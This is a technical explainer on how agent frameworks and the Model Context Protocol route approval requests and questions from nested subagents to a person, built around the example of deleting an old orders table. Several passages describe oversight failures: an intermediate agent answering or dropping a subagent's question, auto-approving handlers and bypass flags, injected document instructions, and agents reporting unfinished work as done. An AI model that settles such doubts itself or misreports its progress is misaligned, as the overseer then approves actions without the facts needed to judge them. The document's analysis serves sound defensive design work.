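| Strands Agents | `interrupt()` in a tool, or in a hook (code that runs at a set moment, such as before a tool call) | A list of answers, each with its interrupt's identifier | Strands Agents covers teams of agents, but not agents used as tools |
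| OpenRouter Agent SDK | `requireApproval`, or an `onToolCalled` function that returns `null` | For `onToolCalled`, a tool output in the next `callModel` call | Nothing in OpenRouter's announcement |

When a function needs approval in Microsoft's Agent Framework, the agent's run completes with a request instead of a final answer. The agent's caller must then get the user's input and pass it into a new run. This is simple if the application calls the agent directly. In Dana's chain, however, the database agent's caller is the code that offers it to the maintenance agent as a tool. If that code checks only for a final answer, the request stops there. Microsoft's tutorial doesn't explain whether the framework's own wrapper for agents passes the request up, so a team would have to test it.

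Strands Agents is more explicit about teams. It supports swarms, in which several agents work on a task together, and graphs, in which agents run in an order set by the developer. An interrupt from an agent in either team appears on the team's overall result, where the application answers it. But the maintenance agent calls the database agent as a tool, and the interrupts guide doesn't cover that arrangement.

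Strands also offers better protection against deleting a table before copying it. A hook that runs before a single tool call can hold that call while others in the same batch still execute, but a hook that runs before the whole batch holds every call until the person answers. The shop could use a batch hook to show Dana the copy and the deletion together. Strands' ready-made approval gate, `HumanInTheLoop`, prompts before every tool that the developer hasn't exempted. It uses interrupts by default, but it can also ask in the terminal or call the developer's own function, for example to send a Slack message.

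Google's ADK lets the person give a more detailed answer. A tool can send a hint, which explains the request, and a payload, which shows the form of the expected reply. In Google's example, an employee asks for time off and the tool requests a manager's approval. The manager replies with a number of approved days, and the tool grants that number or the number requested, whichever is smaller. So a manager can grant three days out of five, whereas `approve` in the OpenAI SDK would allow all five.

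If the developer has turned on ADK's Resume feature, a reply to a confirmation request must include the ID of the invocation (the run) that made it. Otherwise, ADK puts the confirmation in a new invocation. Google labels tool confirmation experimental. It doesn't work with two of ADK's session storage services, `DatabaseSessionService` and `VertexAiSessionService`, which limits its use for requests that have to wait overnight.

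ADK 2.0 adds a way to ask open questions. Google says any node in a workflow can pause the graph with a message and a schema for the reply. The developer chooses how the graph resumes. In a handoff, which here means passing data between steps, the reply goes straight to the next node. According to Google, the paused node doesn't run again, so an email it sent before asking the question isn't sent twice. In re-entry, the paused node runs again with the reply available, much as in LangGraph.

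A node that calls other nodes has to run again on resume, but Google says ADK replays its finished child nodes from checkpoints without executing them again. In Python, ADK pauses by raising an exception, as LangGraph does. Google's *Welcome to ADK 2.0* warns that code catching `BaseException`, the broadest exception class, breaks the pause. The more common `except Exception` disables ADK's automatic retries for that step but apparently lets the pause through.

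OpenRouter's two kinds of tool handle Dana's answer differently. With `requireApproval`, every call waits for a yes or no before it executes. With `onToolCalled`, the developer's function inspects the arguments and either returns a result, so the agent continues, or returns `null`, so the run pauses. Dana's answer then becomes the tool's output, which the model reads. A second function, `onResponseReceived`, can check or change the answer first. A "yes" given this way deletes nothing unless other code acts on it. OpenRouter recommends `requireApproval` for actions like deleting a database, and `onToolCalled` for cases such as payments that need a person only above a certain amount.

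As in LangGraph, all five frameworks accept the decision from whatever program resumes the run. OpenAI's short example prints each pending item and immediately approves it without asking anyone. A Microsoft example sets the user's approval to `True`, with instructions for developers to replace it with real input. Strands has a similar placeholder that answers "y". The frameworks treat the automatic answers in these samples exactly as they would a person's.

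OpenAI describes the reviewer as a person or a policy. For authorized cybersecurity work, it advises developers to check the identity behind each call, show a separate reviewer the exact action, and refuse the action if the review times out. It leaves developers to build these checks into their own software.

Google's reimbursement example requires a manager's approval for amounts above $1,000. Once someone confirms, the TypeScript version returns a message saying the manager approved the payment. The code checks only that the answer was yes, so an employee who confirmed their own $2,500 claim would get the same message.

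## Letting only the top-level agent ask questions: Claude Code and Magentic-UI

LangGraph and the OpenAI Agents SDK carry a nested agent's request to the application without involving the models above it. Claude Code does the same when a subagent needs permission for a tool call, and the user sees a prompt. But a subagent that needs information from the user has to report this to the agent that started it, because normally only the main conversation, which is the orchestrator in Claude Code, has the built-in tool for asking the user a question.

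### Why one agent should do the asking

The best argument for this design is that the orchestrator has more information about the user than any subagent does, since a subagent normally receives little more than its task. Suppose Dana has already told the orchestrator that the shop keeps refunds in a separate table. If the database agent asked her directly whether `orders_2019` includes refunds, she would have to repeat herself. The orchestrator can instead pass down what she said.

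Letting only the orchestrator ask questions also saves Dana's attention. Claude Code lets 20 subagents run at once by default, and if each could open a question, she might face a queue of dialogs from agents she didn't know existed. The orchestrator can merge overlapping questions and put the rest in terms she uses. Her answer then stays in the main conversation, where it can inform later tasks. If she had answered the database agent directly, a file-cleanup agent running at the same time wouldn't have received her answer.

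Letting only the orchestrator ask questions also has a small security benefit. A subagent may have read web pages or files that nobody reviewed, and text in them could lead it to ask Dana a misleading question. The orchestrator might catch such a question before it reaches her, but the same text could mislead the orchestrator too.

Under this view, the orchestrator should settle most questions before it delegates. Anthropic recommends the main conversation for tasks that need frequent back-and-forth, and subagents for self-contained work whose results can be summarized. In the main conversation, Claude asks clarifying questions especially often in plan mode, where it explores the code and proposes a plan before changing anything.

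Anthropic gives a narrower reason for keeping the question tool from subagents. An earlier edition of its manual lists the tool among those that depend on the main conversation's interface or session state. The restriction may therefore have more to do with how the product is built than with a view about which agent should speak to the user.

### How AskUserQuestion works

The tool is called `AskUserQuestion`. Claude writes the questions and the possible answers, and the software shows them to the user. According to Anthropic's guide for the Agent SDK, a library for running Claude Code from another program, each call holds one to four questions with two to four options each. In simplified form, the orchestrator's question to Dana might be:

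```json
{
  "questions": [{
    "question": "Does orders_2019 include refunds?",
    "options": [
      { "label": "Yes" },
      { "label": "No" }
    ],
    "multiSelect": false
  }]
}
```

The application returns Dana's choice as a record that pairs the question's text with the label she picked. It can also offer her an "Other" field and return what she types. If she ignores the options and writes a general reply, the application can send that instead. Dana may need to type her answer because it might be "only the ones before June", which neither option covers.

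In the Agent SDK, questions and permission requests reach the application through the same function, `canUseTool`. The application checks the tool's name to tell them apart. The function can wait indefinitely, but the process must keep running while it does. For long waits, the developer can register a hook that defers the call, so the process exits and the session resumes from storage later.

Before version 2.1.200, Claude Code's question dialogs continued by themselves by default, presumably after some time without a reply. According to the release notes in *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.200*, they now wait for an answer by default, with an optional idle timeout. The new default suits cases like Dana's four-hour meeting, where an orchestrator that stopped waiting would have had to guess about the refunds.

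In cloud sessions of Cowork, another Anthropic product, a hook (a program that ran after the tool call) could replace the user's answer to `AskUserQuestion` before Claude read it. Anthropic removed that ability on November 9, so Claude now reads the original answer (Anthropic, 2026).

A developer can't give an ordinary subagent the `AskUserQuestion` tool by listing it in the subagent's definition, because Claude Code removes it. A fork, which is a subagent that inherits the whole conversation so far, may be an exception. Anthropic's manual says forks skip this filter and receive their parent's exact set of tools. But the Agent SDK guide says `AskUserQuestion` isn't available in subagents started through the Agent tool, which Claude can also use to start a fork, so it's unclear whether a fork's question would reach the user. A fork has less need to ask, though, because it starts with everything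 Dana has said.

### How permission prompts came to reach the user

Claude Code took longer to support permission prompts for all subagents than its current manual suggests. A subagent can run in the foreground, where the main conversation waits for it, or in the background, where the user and the main agent carry on. Foreground subagents passed their prompts through to the user. When a background subagent made a call that needed the user's approval, Claude Code automatically denied it.

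Anthropic's *v2.1.172*, released on June 10, 2026, let subagents start their own subagents, up to five levels deep. For the next twelve days, a chain like Dana's was possible, but a database agent running in the background couldn't get permission for anything that required a prompt. Since *v2.1.186*, released on June 22, the prompt appears in the main session and names the subagent that is asking. Pressing Esc denies that one call and leaves the subagent running.

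Version 2.1.198 then made subagents run in the background by default. If this default had come first, most subagents would have lost the ability to get permission, and users might have noticed only that tasks came back unfinished.

Until version 2.1.211, Claude also sometimes reported results for a background subagent that hadn't finished. Dana could have read that the old order data was gone while the request to delete it was still waiting for her. Claude now waits for a completion notice before it reports, and if she asks earlier, it tells her the subagent is still running.

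The limit on how deeply subagents can be nested has changed several times. Classmethod's *Claude Code v2.1.217 Major Updates* (2026) describes a July release in which subagents no longer started their own subagents unless the user changed a setting. The current manual gives a default of three layers below the main conversation, which the user can raise or lower. Dana's chain needs two layers. If the shop set the limit to one, the maintenance agent wouldn't receive the tool for starting agents, so it would have to do the database work itself, and the permission prompt would name the maintenance agent.

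On November 6, Anthropic added an optional setting for unattended work, `permissions.denyInsteadOfPrompting`, that restores automatic denial. Any call that would otherwise wait for a prompt fails immediately, including in subagents, and the agent continues. This suits a nightly script, where an unanswered prompt would hold up the work until morning. In Dana's chain, the deletion would not happen, and she would learn of the denial only if the agents mentioned it.

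A pause in LangGraph holds up the whole run, but the background design lets Dana keep talking to the orchestrator while the database agent waits. She may therefore be in the middle of something else when the prompt appears, and the agent it names is two levels below the one she is talking to.

### The deletion reaches Dana, but the question might not

Suppose the shop runs Dana's chain in Claude Code, with a permission prompt on the delete function. The database agent finds `orders_2019` and isn't sure whether the table includes refunds, which the accountants have to keep for longer. It can't ask Dana, so it can guess, look for clues in the database, or stop and return the question to the maintenance agent.

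If it stops, its final report might read: "I have not deleted `orders_2019`. Does it include refunds? If so, part of it must stay." The report then enters the maintenance agent's context as a tool result. Claude Code scans such reports for text that imitates its own messages or mentions permission settings, but the scan never removes or rewords anything, so any later loss of information comes from the models.

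The maintenance agent has several ways to respond:

- It relays the question faithfully. The orchestrator calls `AskUserQuestion`, and Dana answers.
- It answers the question itself. It sees a separate `refunds` table, concludes that `orders_2019` has none, and tells the database agent to go ahead.
- It shortens the question. Its summary to the orchestrator says that `orders_2019` "needs review", and the orchestrator, which doesn't know about the refunds, decides that the review can wait.
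- It drops the question. It reports the tables it did clean up, and Dana reads that the cleanup went well.

The first path works but is slow. In an interactive terminal session, a subagent that starts background subagents waits for their results before it finishes, and only the top subagent's summary returns to the main conversation. If the maintenance agent started five database agents for five tables, the refund question might stay in its context until all five had finished.

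Dana's answer then has to go back down the chain. When a subagent finishes, its caller receives an identifier, which it can pass to the `SendMessage` tool to resume the subagent with its full history. The orchestrator can resume the maintenance agent with the answer, and the maintenance agent can pass it on to the database agent in the same way. Each step depends on a model deciding to resume the old agent and repeating the answer correctly. The built-in Explore and Plan subagents can't be resumed, so if one of them raises a question, Claude has to start a new one and include the answer in its task.

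If at least one other agent in the session has a name, a subagent with `SendMessage` starts with a list of agents it can write to, including `main`, the main conversation. The database agent could then send the refund question straight to the orchestrator, so the maintenance agent couldn't drop it. The orchestrator's model would still decide whether to show it to Dana.

The second path, where the maintenance agent answers the question itself, is the most troubling because the permission prompt seems to protect Dana. The database agent treats the answer as an ordinary instruction from its caller, resumes, and calls the delete function on `orders_2019`. Dana gets a prompt that names the database agent and the call, and she approves it because she did ask for old data to be removed. The prompt doesn't have to show that the database agent doubted whether the table was safe to delete, or that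 the maintenance agent settled the doubt by guessing, which might have changed her mind.

Developers can reduce this risk by giving the delete function an argument for unresolved doubts:

```json
{
  "table": "orders_2019",
  "unresolved": "Could not confirm with the user whether this table includes refunds."
}
```

An application that shows the call's arguments would then show Dana the doubt next to the action. The model still has to fill in the argument accurately, and it might leave the doubt out after the maintenance agent's confident reply. An instruction to list every question that a person didn't answer would help, but the model might not follow it.

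### Agent teams

Claude Code also has agent teams, in which Claude starts and supervises several separate sessions, called teammates. With this feature on, if Claude names a subagent when starting it from the main conversation of an interactive session, the subagent usually launches as a teammate. Claude may do this without the user asking for a name.

Teammates make two similar kinds of request, which go to different places. The first is a request to use a tool. An April 2026 entry in Anthropic's release notes lists a fix for a crash in the permission dialog when a teammate requested tool permission, which implies that these requests open a dialog for the user, as a subagent's do. The new setting for automatic denial also covers teammates.

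The second is a request to approve a plan. A teammate can work out a plan before it changes anything, and the reply is a structured message of type `plan_approval_response`, which agents send through `SendMessage`. So the approval apparently comes from another agent, most likely the one supervising the team. If the database agent were a teammate, the orchestrator could approve its plan to remove `orders_2019`, and Dana might never see the plan.

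"Approval" can refer to a plan or a tool call, which could confuse anyone who later reads the logs. An approved plan doesn't authorize the deletion, because no agent's message can answer a pending permission prompt, so Dana would still have to approve the delete call. But she would be deciding on the last step of a plan that somebody else had approved, and a plan can include many steps that don't trigger a prompt, such as choosing which tables to examine.

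### Magentic-UI: the user as part of the plan

Microsoft's Magentic-UI (2025), a research prototype for browsing the web, writing code and working with files, also puts one agent in charge of the conversation. Its orchestrator drafts a plan, which the user can edit before work starts. The orchestrator then assigns each step to a specialist, such as an agent that controls a browser. It can also assign a step to the user, such as logging in to a website, and continue afterwards.

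This settles some questions earlier than Claude Code's subagents can. If the plan for Dana's cleanup included the line "delete `orders_2019`", she could strike it out or add a note about refunds before any agent touched the database. It helps less with questions that come up halfway through. The refund question might well be one of those, because nobody knows which tables are candidates for deletion until the maintenance agent has looked.

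Magentic-UI handles approval separately from planning, using what Microsoft calls action guards. Before an action that may be hard to undo, the system stops and asks the user. The developer can mark an action as always or never needing approval, or let a language model judge each case. Dana's deletion would belong in the "always" group, because otherwise the approval request would depend on the model recognizing that the rows couldn't be recovered.

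Microsoft also tested the system on benchmark tasks with language models playing the user. One simulated user ran on a stronger model than the agents did, and another had extra information about how to solve the task. The agents solved more tasks with either simulated user than they did alone, and the one with extra information helped more.

This is evidence that an orchestrator can make good use of a person who has information it lacks. It is weaker evidence that only the orchestrator should ask, because the experiment didn't test a setup where each specialist asks the user its own questions. A simulated user is also easier to work with than Dana, because it reads every question in full, answers immediately, and doesn't get tired of being asked.

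### When the orchestrator is the problem

The main objection to this view is that a subagent can't get help if the agent above it has made the mistake. Suppose Dana said "clean up the old data" and meant log files, but the orchestrator thought she meant order records and wrote the maintenance agent's task on that basis. The database agent notices that the table looks like financial data and wants to check whether this is what the user wants. It can't ask Dana, the only person who could correct the mistake, so its question goes to the maintenance agent, which has only the orchestrator's task message to go by, and then perhaps to the orchestrator, which already believes it understood Dana. Both have reason to answer yes.

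The same would happen if a document the orchestrator had read contained a hidden instruction to delete the orders. Claude Code tries to protect the main agent from its subagents by scanning their reports and putting them under a header with a warning that any instructions or claims of approval inside carry no authority from the user. But messages to a subagent from the agent that launched it count as normal direction, because delegation wouldn't work otherwise.

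Defenders' most important reply is that the permission prompt doesn't depend on the orchestrator. The delete call stops until Dana answers, unless a permission mode or a standing approval already covers it. This protects the rows if she reads the prompt carefully, but it doesn't catch mistakes that never trigger a prompt. For example, if the database agent were producing a sales report and left out refunds because of a wrong assumption, every call might be read-only, and Dana would receive wrong figures.

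Dana can also go to the subagent herself. Claude Code's terminal shows running subagents as a tree below the prompt, and she can open any of them, read what it has done and type a message that goes straight to it. Since November 6, she can reopen subagents that finished earlier in the session. But she has to start the conversation, and without seeing the database agent's question, she wouldn't know to look two levels down.

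Developers can also build their own way for a subagent to ask a person. Claude Code withholds its question tool from subagents, but background subagents keep all tools from Model Context Protocol servers. A shop could run a small server with an `ask_operations_manager` tool and make it available to the database agent. The shop would be responsible for everything the built-in tool handles, including how long to wait and what happens if nobody answers. Anthropic's SDK guide suggests custom tools for collecting structured input and connecting external approval systems, although it doesn't discuss them as a way around the restriction on subagents.

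This last option gives up the single voice that the view recommends, so it makes sense to use it sparingly. The orchestrator can answer most of a subagent's questions as well as Dana could, and often faster. The exceptions are questions about whether the task is right and questions that decide whether an irreversible action is safe, such as the refund question. A subagent that can't ask a person such a question should leave the table alone and say why, because a delayed cleanup is much easier to fix than a deleted table.

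## Passing requests through the tool client: elicitation in the Model Context Protocol

A custom tool such as `ask_operations_manager` helps only the organization that builds it. The third view is that the protocol between agents and tools should carry such requests for everyone. A program that needs something from a person sends a standard message to the client that called it, and the client decides how to involve its user. If that client is an agent with a caller of its own, it has to send a similar message to its caller.

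The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data. An MCP client sends requests, such as tool calls, to an MCP server, which carries them out and returns the results.

This arrangement suits chains whose agents don't share a framework. A message can go to a server that another company wrote in another language, whereas LangGraph's exception can't leave the program that raised it. The client can also choose how to reach the person, since it may be a terminal, a phone app or a chat window, and the Model Context Protocol specification doesn't prescribe an interface. But every program in the chain has to handle its part of the exchange, and the program at the bottom can't check whether the others did.

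### A form with three possible answers

In form mode, the server describes a small form and the client shows it to the user. If the database agent were a tool behind an MCP server, its request to Dana might be:

```json
{
  "method": "elicitation/create",
  "params": {
    "mode": "form",
    "message": "Delete all 41,200 rows of orders_2019? This cannot be undone.",
    "requestedSchema": {
      "type": "object",
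      "properties": {
        "table": {
          "type": "string",
          "title": "Type the table's name to confirm"
        }
      },
      "required": ["table"]
    }
  }
}
```

The `message` explains the request. The server's own code can write it, so it can take the row count straight from the database, whereas an approval item in the OpenAI SDK contains only the arguments that the model wrote. The `requestedSchema` describes the expected answer. MCP limits it to a flat list of fields for text, numbers, yes-or-no values and choices from a list, which keeps the form simple for clients to build. A server can't nest groups of fields, but it could list five old tables and let Dana tick the ones to delete.

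If Dana types the name and submits the form, the client returns:

```json
{ "action": "accept", "content": { "table": "orders_2019" } }
```

The action is `decline` if Dana clicks a button to refuse, and `cancel` if she closes the form without choosing. The server might offer an alternative after a refusal but ask again later after a cancellation. A client also returns `cancel` when, for example, a browser page fails to load, so `cancel` doesn't show that Dana saw the request.

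Fixed answers remove the danger described earlier, where an approval step in LangGraph could read a structured rejection as a yes, but a smaller one remains. Suppose the form had a checkbox labelled "Delete the table", and Dana left it empty and clicked Submit. The client would return `accept`, because she submitted the form, with the value `false` inside. A server that checked only the action would delete the table. Default values add to the risk, because a server can suggest an answer for each field, and clients that support defaults should fill it in beforehand. If the checkbox were already ticked, one careless click on Submit would approve the deletion. Having Dana type the table's name avoids both problems, as long as the server checks that it matches the table it is about to delete.

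MCP requires clients to show which server is requesting the information, to let the user review and change the answers before sending them, and to offer clear ways to decline or cancel. Servers must not use a form to collect passwords or payment credentials, because the client can read the answers. For these they must use URL mode, which sends the user to a web page.

### Why the open connection had to go

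MCP added elicitation in its June 18, 2025 version. In that version, as Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2025) describes, the server sent the client an `elicitation/create` request in the middle of a tool call and waited for the response. The client had declared at the start of the connection that it could handle such requests. This was convenient for developers because a tool's code could pause on one line and continue from the next when the answer arrived.

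The original design worked well when the server was a single process, but badly when a company ran many copies of the server behind a load balancer, which sends each incoming request to any available copy. *Multi Round-Trip Requests* (Roth, McCaffrey and Zimmerman, 2026), the proposal that replaced the design, describes how it fails. The client's tool call reaches copy A, which opens a stream to the client and sends the question. The user answers, and the client sends the answer as a separate request, which the load balancer passes to copy B. Copy A is still waiting for the answer, and copy B has received it without having sent the question.

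Companies could get around this by giving all the copies a shared database for matching answers to questions, but that is expensive for something like a weather tool that otherwise needs no database. Or they could configure the load balancer to send everything from one client to the same copy, but that spreads the work unevenly and loses the call if that copy crashes. Either way, the tool call stayed in one machine's memory, although a person might take days or months to answer, or never answer.

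If Dana's database agent and maintenance agent each ran behind a server, two connections would have to stay open throughout her four-hour meeting, and either could time out before she answered.

According to Roth and colleagues, many remote servers barely used elicitation, or couldn't use it at all, because of this burden. One example is Supabase, which hosts databases. Its head of product, Inian Parameshwaran, says in the announcement of the new version (Model Context Protocol, 2026) that Supabase's server couldn't easily support elicitation because it keeps no state between requests. With the new design, he says, its tools can confirm with the user before creating a project that costs money or running a query that would delete data.

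### Asking by ending the call

The July 28, 2026 version of MCP removed requests from servers to clients. A server that needs input now ends the call with a result that lists what is missing, and the client calls again with the answers. The protocol's name for this is multi round-trip requests.

Take the last step of Dana's chain, where the maintenance agent is the client and the database agent is a tool. The maintenance agent's software sends a normal call:

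```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 71,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "database_agent",
    "arguments": { "task": "Remove the old table orders_2019" }
  }
}
```

The `id` lets the client match a result to its request. The database server counts the rows, finds that it needs a confirmation, and returns:

```jsonc
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 71,
  "result": {
    "resultType": "input_required",
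    "inputRequests": {
      "confirm_delete": {
        // the elicitation/create request shown above
      }
    },
    "requestState": "db-state"
  }
}
```

Each field has a separate job:

- `resultType` tells the client how to read the result. An ordinary result has the type `complete`.
- `inputRequests` holds one or more requests, each under a name that the server chooses. The client uses the same names in its answers, so their order doesn't matter.
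- `requestState` holds whatever the server wants to remember, as a string that only the server needs to understand. The client must send it back unchanged and must not try to read it.

Call 71 is now over. Nobody has to keep a connection or a process open while Dana is in her meeting. When the client has her answer, it sends the original call again with two additions:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
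  "id": 72,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "database_agent",
    "arguments": { "task": "Remove the old table orders_2019" },
    "inputResponses": {
      "confirm_delete": {
        "action": "accept",
        "content": { "table": "orders_2019" }
      }
    },
    "requestState": "db-state"
  }
}
```

The retry must have a new `id` because it is an independent request. Any copy of the server can handle it, since it contains the call, the answer and the saved state. The Model Context Protocol specification's chapter *Multi Round-Trip Requests* also lets the server reply with another `input_required` result if an answer is missing or raises a new question.

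Roth and McCaffrey (2026), in an earlier draft of *Multi Round-Trip Requests*, show this with a bug tracker. A client asks to mark bug 4522 as resolved, and the server returns a form for the user to choose a resolution. The user picks "Duplicate", which triggers a second rule, so the server returns another form for the number of the original bug and puts "Duplicate" into `requestState`. The user enters 4301, and the client sends it back with the state. The server then has both answers without having stored either.

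The `requestState` field also helps when a company updates its server between question and answer. If the new version needs an extra answer, it can keep the answers it already has in `requestState` and ask only for what is missing. A paused run in the OpenAI SDK, however, needs a compatible version of the code to resume.

An `input_required` result doesn't always involve a person. `inputRequests` may also contain a request for text from the client's language model, or for a list of the directories the server may use, although MCP is phasing out both kinds of request. An overloaded server can also return `requestState` alone. The client may then retry at once, and another copy of the server continues the work.

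### Questions only during a call

A server can ask the user a question only while it is handling a request from a client, and since July 2026 that request must call a tool, read a resource or fetch a prompt. Model Context Protocol's *Require Server requests to be associated with a Client request* (2026) is meant to stop servers from contacting users unprompted. Its example of forbidden code is a background job that runs every minute and sends its own request.

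The group gives several reasons for the rule. Connections become simpler because a server never has to reach a client that isn't waiting for it. Users can see that a question appeared because of something they started. The client can link each question to an operation, which helps it decide whether to provide the information. The rule broke almost nothing, since a GitHub search found only one project that didn't already follow it, and that project belonged to the proposal's author.

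The second reason is weaker in a chain. The maintenance agent makes the call that leads to the database server's question. Dana typed only "clean up old data", perhaps hours earlier, so she may not see how the form relates to her request.

The rule also limits what the database server can do on its own. If it detects at night that `orders_2019` has passed its retention date, it can't send Dana a form. It has to wait for a client to call it, or use another route such as email.

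### Dana's approval through two servers

Now put the maintenance agent behind a server too. The orchestrator's application is a client of the maintenance server, and the maintenance server is a client of the database server. Dana's approval then takes these steps:

1. The orchestrator's client calls the tool `clean_up` on the maintenance server, with `id` 1.
2. The maintenance agent calls the database agent, with `id` 71.
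3. The database server ends call 71 with an `input_required` result.
4. The maintenance server ends call 1 with an `input_required` result of its own.
5. The orchestrator's client shows Dana the form, and she types `orders_2019`.
6. The client sends `clean_up` again, with `id` 2, her answer and the maintenance server's state.
7. The maintenance server sends the database call again, with `id` 72, her answer and the database server's state.
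8. The database server deletes the rows, and ordinary results travel back up.

Step 4 is where the developers of the maintenance server have to write, or find, code that builds a new message:

```jsonc
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 1,
  "result": {
    "resultType": "input_required",
    "inputRequests": {
      "orders_2019_confirm": {
        "method": "elicitation/create",
        "params": {
          "mode": "form",
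          "message": "The database server asks: Delete all 41,200 rows of orders_2019? This cannot be undone.",
          "requestedSchema": {
            // the same field for the table's name
          }
        }
      }
    },
    "requestState": "maintenance-state"
  }
}
```

The request has a new name here because names must be unique within one result. If the maintenance agent had called the database agent for two tables, it would have received two requests called `confirm_delete`. The maintenance server therefore has to remember which answer belongs to which call. It also has to keep `db-state` for step 7, either in its own storage or inside `maintenance-state`.

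The specification covers one client and one server. Its chapters on elicitation and multi round-trip requests don't define how a server in the middle should relay a request from the server below it. A developer could copy the message word for word, shorten it or have a model rewrite it. The middle server could ask Dana, "Some old tables need cleaning up. Continue?" without violating the specification, then return Dana's yes as the answer to the database server's precise question.

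The rule that the client must show which server sent the request also becomes less useful. The orchestrator's client connects only to the maintenance server, so that is the only server it can reliably identify. In the example above, Dana learns about the database server only because the maintenance server included it in the text.

When the server ends call 1, the maintenance agent's model is still mid-task, waiting for the database agent. MCP returns the state string but doesn't restore the agent's run. If the server started the maintenance agent afresh at step 6, the model might pick a different table, and Dana's answer would arrive for a call that no longer existed. The server therefore also needs something like LangGraph's checkpoints to save the run. If the maintenance agent were a LangGraph program, LangChain's beta feature that turns an elicitation into an interrupt could provide part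 of this, but the server would still have to turn the interrupt into its own `input_required` result.

Roth and colleagues expected some tools, such as one that gives access to an agent, to accumulate too much state for a simple retry. For these they recommend Tasks, now an optional extension of MCP. The server returns a handle for the running work. The client checks on it with `tasks/get` and delivers a person's answer with `tasks/update`, according to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026). The question doesn't end the task, so the client doesn't have to repeat its call. This is probably the better fit for a chain of agents, if both sides of each connection support it.

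AWS sells a ready-made relay, AgentCore Gateway, which stands between clients and a company's MCP servers. It forwards a server's elicitation to the client and replaces the request's `id` with one it generates. With older versions of MCP, the client's answer must carry the gateway's `id`, or the gateway rejects it. If the connection to the server behind the gateway breaks, the client is supposed to send the original tool call again. A gateway only forwards requests, but a maintenance agent also has a model that could answer the question, so its developers must decide whether to let it.

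### A client that can't ask

Before a server sends a form, it has to know that the client can show one. Since July 2026, the client declares this with every request, in a block of metadata:

```json
{
  "_meta": {
    "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientCapabilities": {
      "elicitation": { "form": {} }
    }
  }
}
```

A server must not send an elicitation to a client that hasn't declared support for it. If the orchestrator were a nightly script that declared nothing, the maintenance server couldn't pass a form up to it, so the database server's request would stop at the maintenance server or never be sent.

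Where it stops depends on what the maintenance server declares in its own call. If it copies the orchestrator's declaration, the database server can detect immediately that nobody can answer. If it always declares support, because its software can process forms, the database server sends a question that can't reach anyone. Under the older versions, a client made this declaration once per connection, so a maintenance server that used one connection to the database server for several callers couldn't have indicated that Dana was reachable and the script was not.

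MCP has an error for this case, `MissingRequiredClientCapability`, which AWS's gateway returns when one of its own questions needs a capability the client hasn't declared. But the ban covers only the form, so a careless developer could write a delete tool that asks when it can and deletes without asking when it can't, and the tool would still follow the rules on elicitation. If an action is irreversible, the tool should return the error without acting.

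### Who fills in the form

In the specification, the client gathers the requested information "from the user or other sources" between the question and the retry. The wording is broad partly because the same exchange carries requests for a model's text or a list of directories, which don't need a person. For elicitations, MCP defines `accept` to mean that the user explicitly approved and submitted the form. A client that lets its model fill in the form arguably violates that definition, but the server can't detect this because the answer has no field for who gave it.

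The answer comes from a handler, a function that the client's developer registers. The Ruby library's client calls the handler and sends the retry automatically, as Model Context Protocol's *Multi-Round-Trip Results* explains. In the TypeScript library's examples, a few lines of test code replace the user interface. This design makes sense because only the application can show the user a form. But as in the approval frameworks, a yes that the handler returns automatically counts the same as one from Dana.

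Daniel Vaughan's *MCP Server Elicitations in Codex CLI* (2026), a blog post about OpenAI's coding agent, reports that Codex normally applies its approval policy to elicitations. With the option `--dangerously-bypass-approvals-and-sandbox`, it approves all of them without showing the user anything. A developer who uses that option knows they are giving up the chance to review requests, but the answer sent to the database server doesn't indicate that no one was asked.

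It matters whether the form asks for information or permission. A correct answer to the refund question is equally useful whether it comes from Dana or the accountants' documentation, but the value of a permission depends on who gives it. If an agent accepts the deletion on Dana's behalf, it makes a decision that the server's form was designed to leave to her.

With a single connection, the client is the user's own software, so it is fair to let the user choose how it answers. In Dana's chain, though, the database server's client is the maintenance server, which another company might run and which Dana may never have heard of, and she didn't choose its handler. Requiring her to type the table's name would stop a handler that accepts every form without reading it, but a handler that uses a model could copy the name from the message.

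The specification also requires servers to bind each elicitation to the identity of the client and user, and forbids them to trust an identity that the client merely claims. In a relay, the credentials a server checks might identify the maintenance server rather than Dana, depending on how the company set up access.

### When the retry repeats the action

As in LangGraph, the retry runs the tool's code from the beginning, so the database agent would email the finance team twice. Roth and McCaffrey acknowledge that the new style appeals to programmers less than a simple pause does, because programmers can't assume that the same process will handle both calls.

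A note in `requestState` survives the pause, unlike a flag in LangGraph's state. The database server can write "finance team notified" into `requestState` when it returns the form. The client sends the note back when it retries, so the server skips the email. But if the connection breaks before the first result reaches the client, the client has no state to return and starts over, and the finance team gets a second email.

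A break after the approval is more serious. Suppose Dana accepts and the database server deletes the rows, but the connection fails before the result arrives. Under the July 2026 rules, the client has to send the lost request again with a new `id`. The new request contains the same task, state and answer from Dana, and nothing in it shows that the server has already acted. If someone has restored the rows from a backup in the meantime, the server deletes them again. If the task were a customer refund, the server would pay it twice.

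Because the `id` is new, the server can't use it to recognize a repeated request. Under MCP's guidance, servers should protect `requestState` against tampering and tie it to one user, one request and a short period, but these measures don't guarantee that it is used only once. A server that must act only once has to enforce that itself. TinyFish's *the protocol learned to stop and ask* quotes US National Security Agency guidance that idempotency "is not directly enforced by MCP".

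The unique key suggested for LangGraph's email also works here if the database server puts it into `requestState` and records it when deleting the rows. Every copy of the server then needs access to the same record, which brings back some of the shared storage that the redesign was meant to make unnecessary. A database server can save the record in the same transaction as the deletion, so that either both happen or neither does. This is harder to guarantee for a server that sends email or moves money through an outside system.

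The short expiry also conflicts with long waits. If the state expires after ten minutes and Dana's meeting lasts four hours, the server has to reject her answer and ask again. The developers have to balance giving people enough time to answer against limiting misuse.

### Which clients can show the form

The official list of MCP clients tracks elicitation as a separate feature. FlowMCP's *Clients and Compatibility* (2026), which refers readers to that list, counted 16 clients with elicitation on May 24, 2026, against more than 46 that could call tools. The 16 included the widely used coding agents Claude Code, Codex and Cursor, as well as Claude Desktop and Postman. So about a third of the clients could show Dana a form. The count comes from a third party and predates the July version.

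A client that supports elicitation may not support the new exchange. Libraries for TypeScript, Python, Go and C# adopted it on the day of the release, but applications take longer. A compatibility table by Zuplo, which sells API management software, lists the connectors in Claude's web, desktop and mobile apps as still using the older connection style, which starts with a handshake. It lists Google's Gemini CLI as using the June 2025 version, and gives no version for Codex or Cursor because their makers don't publish one.

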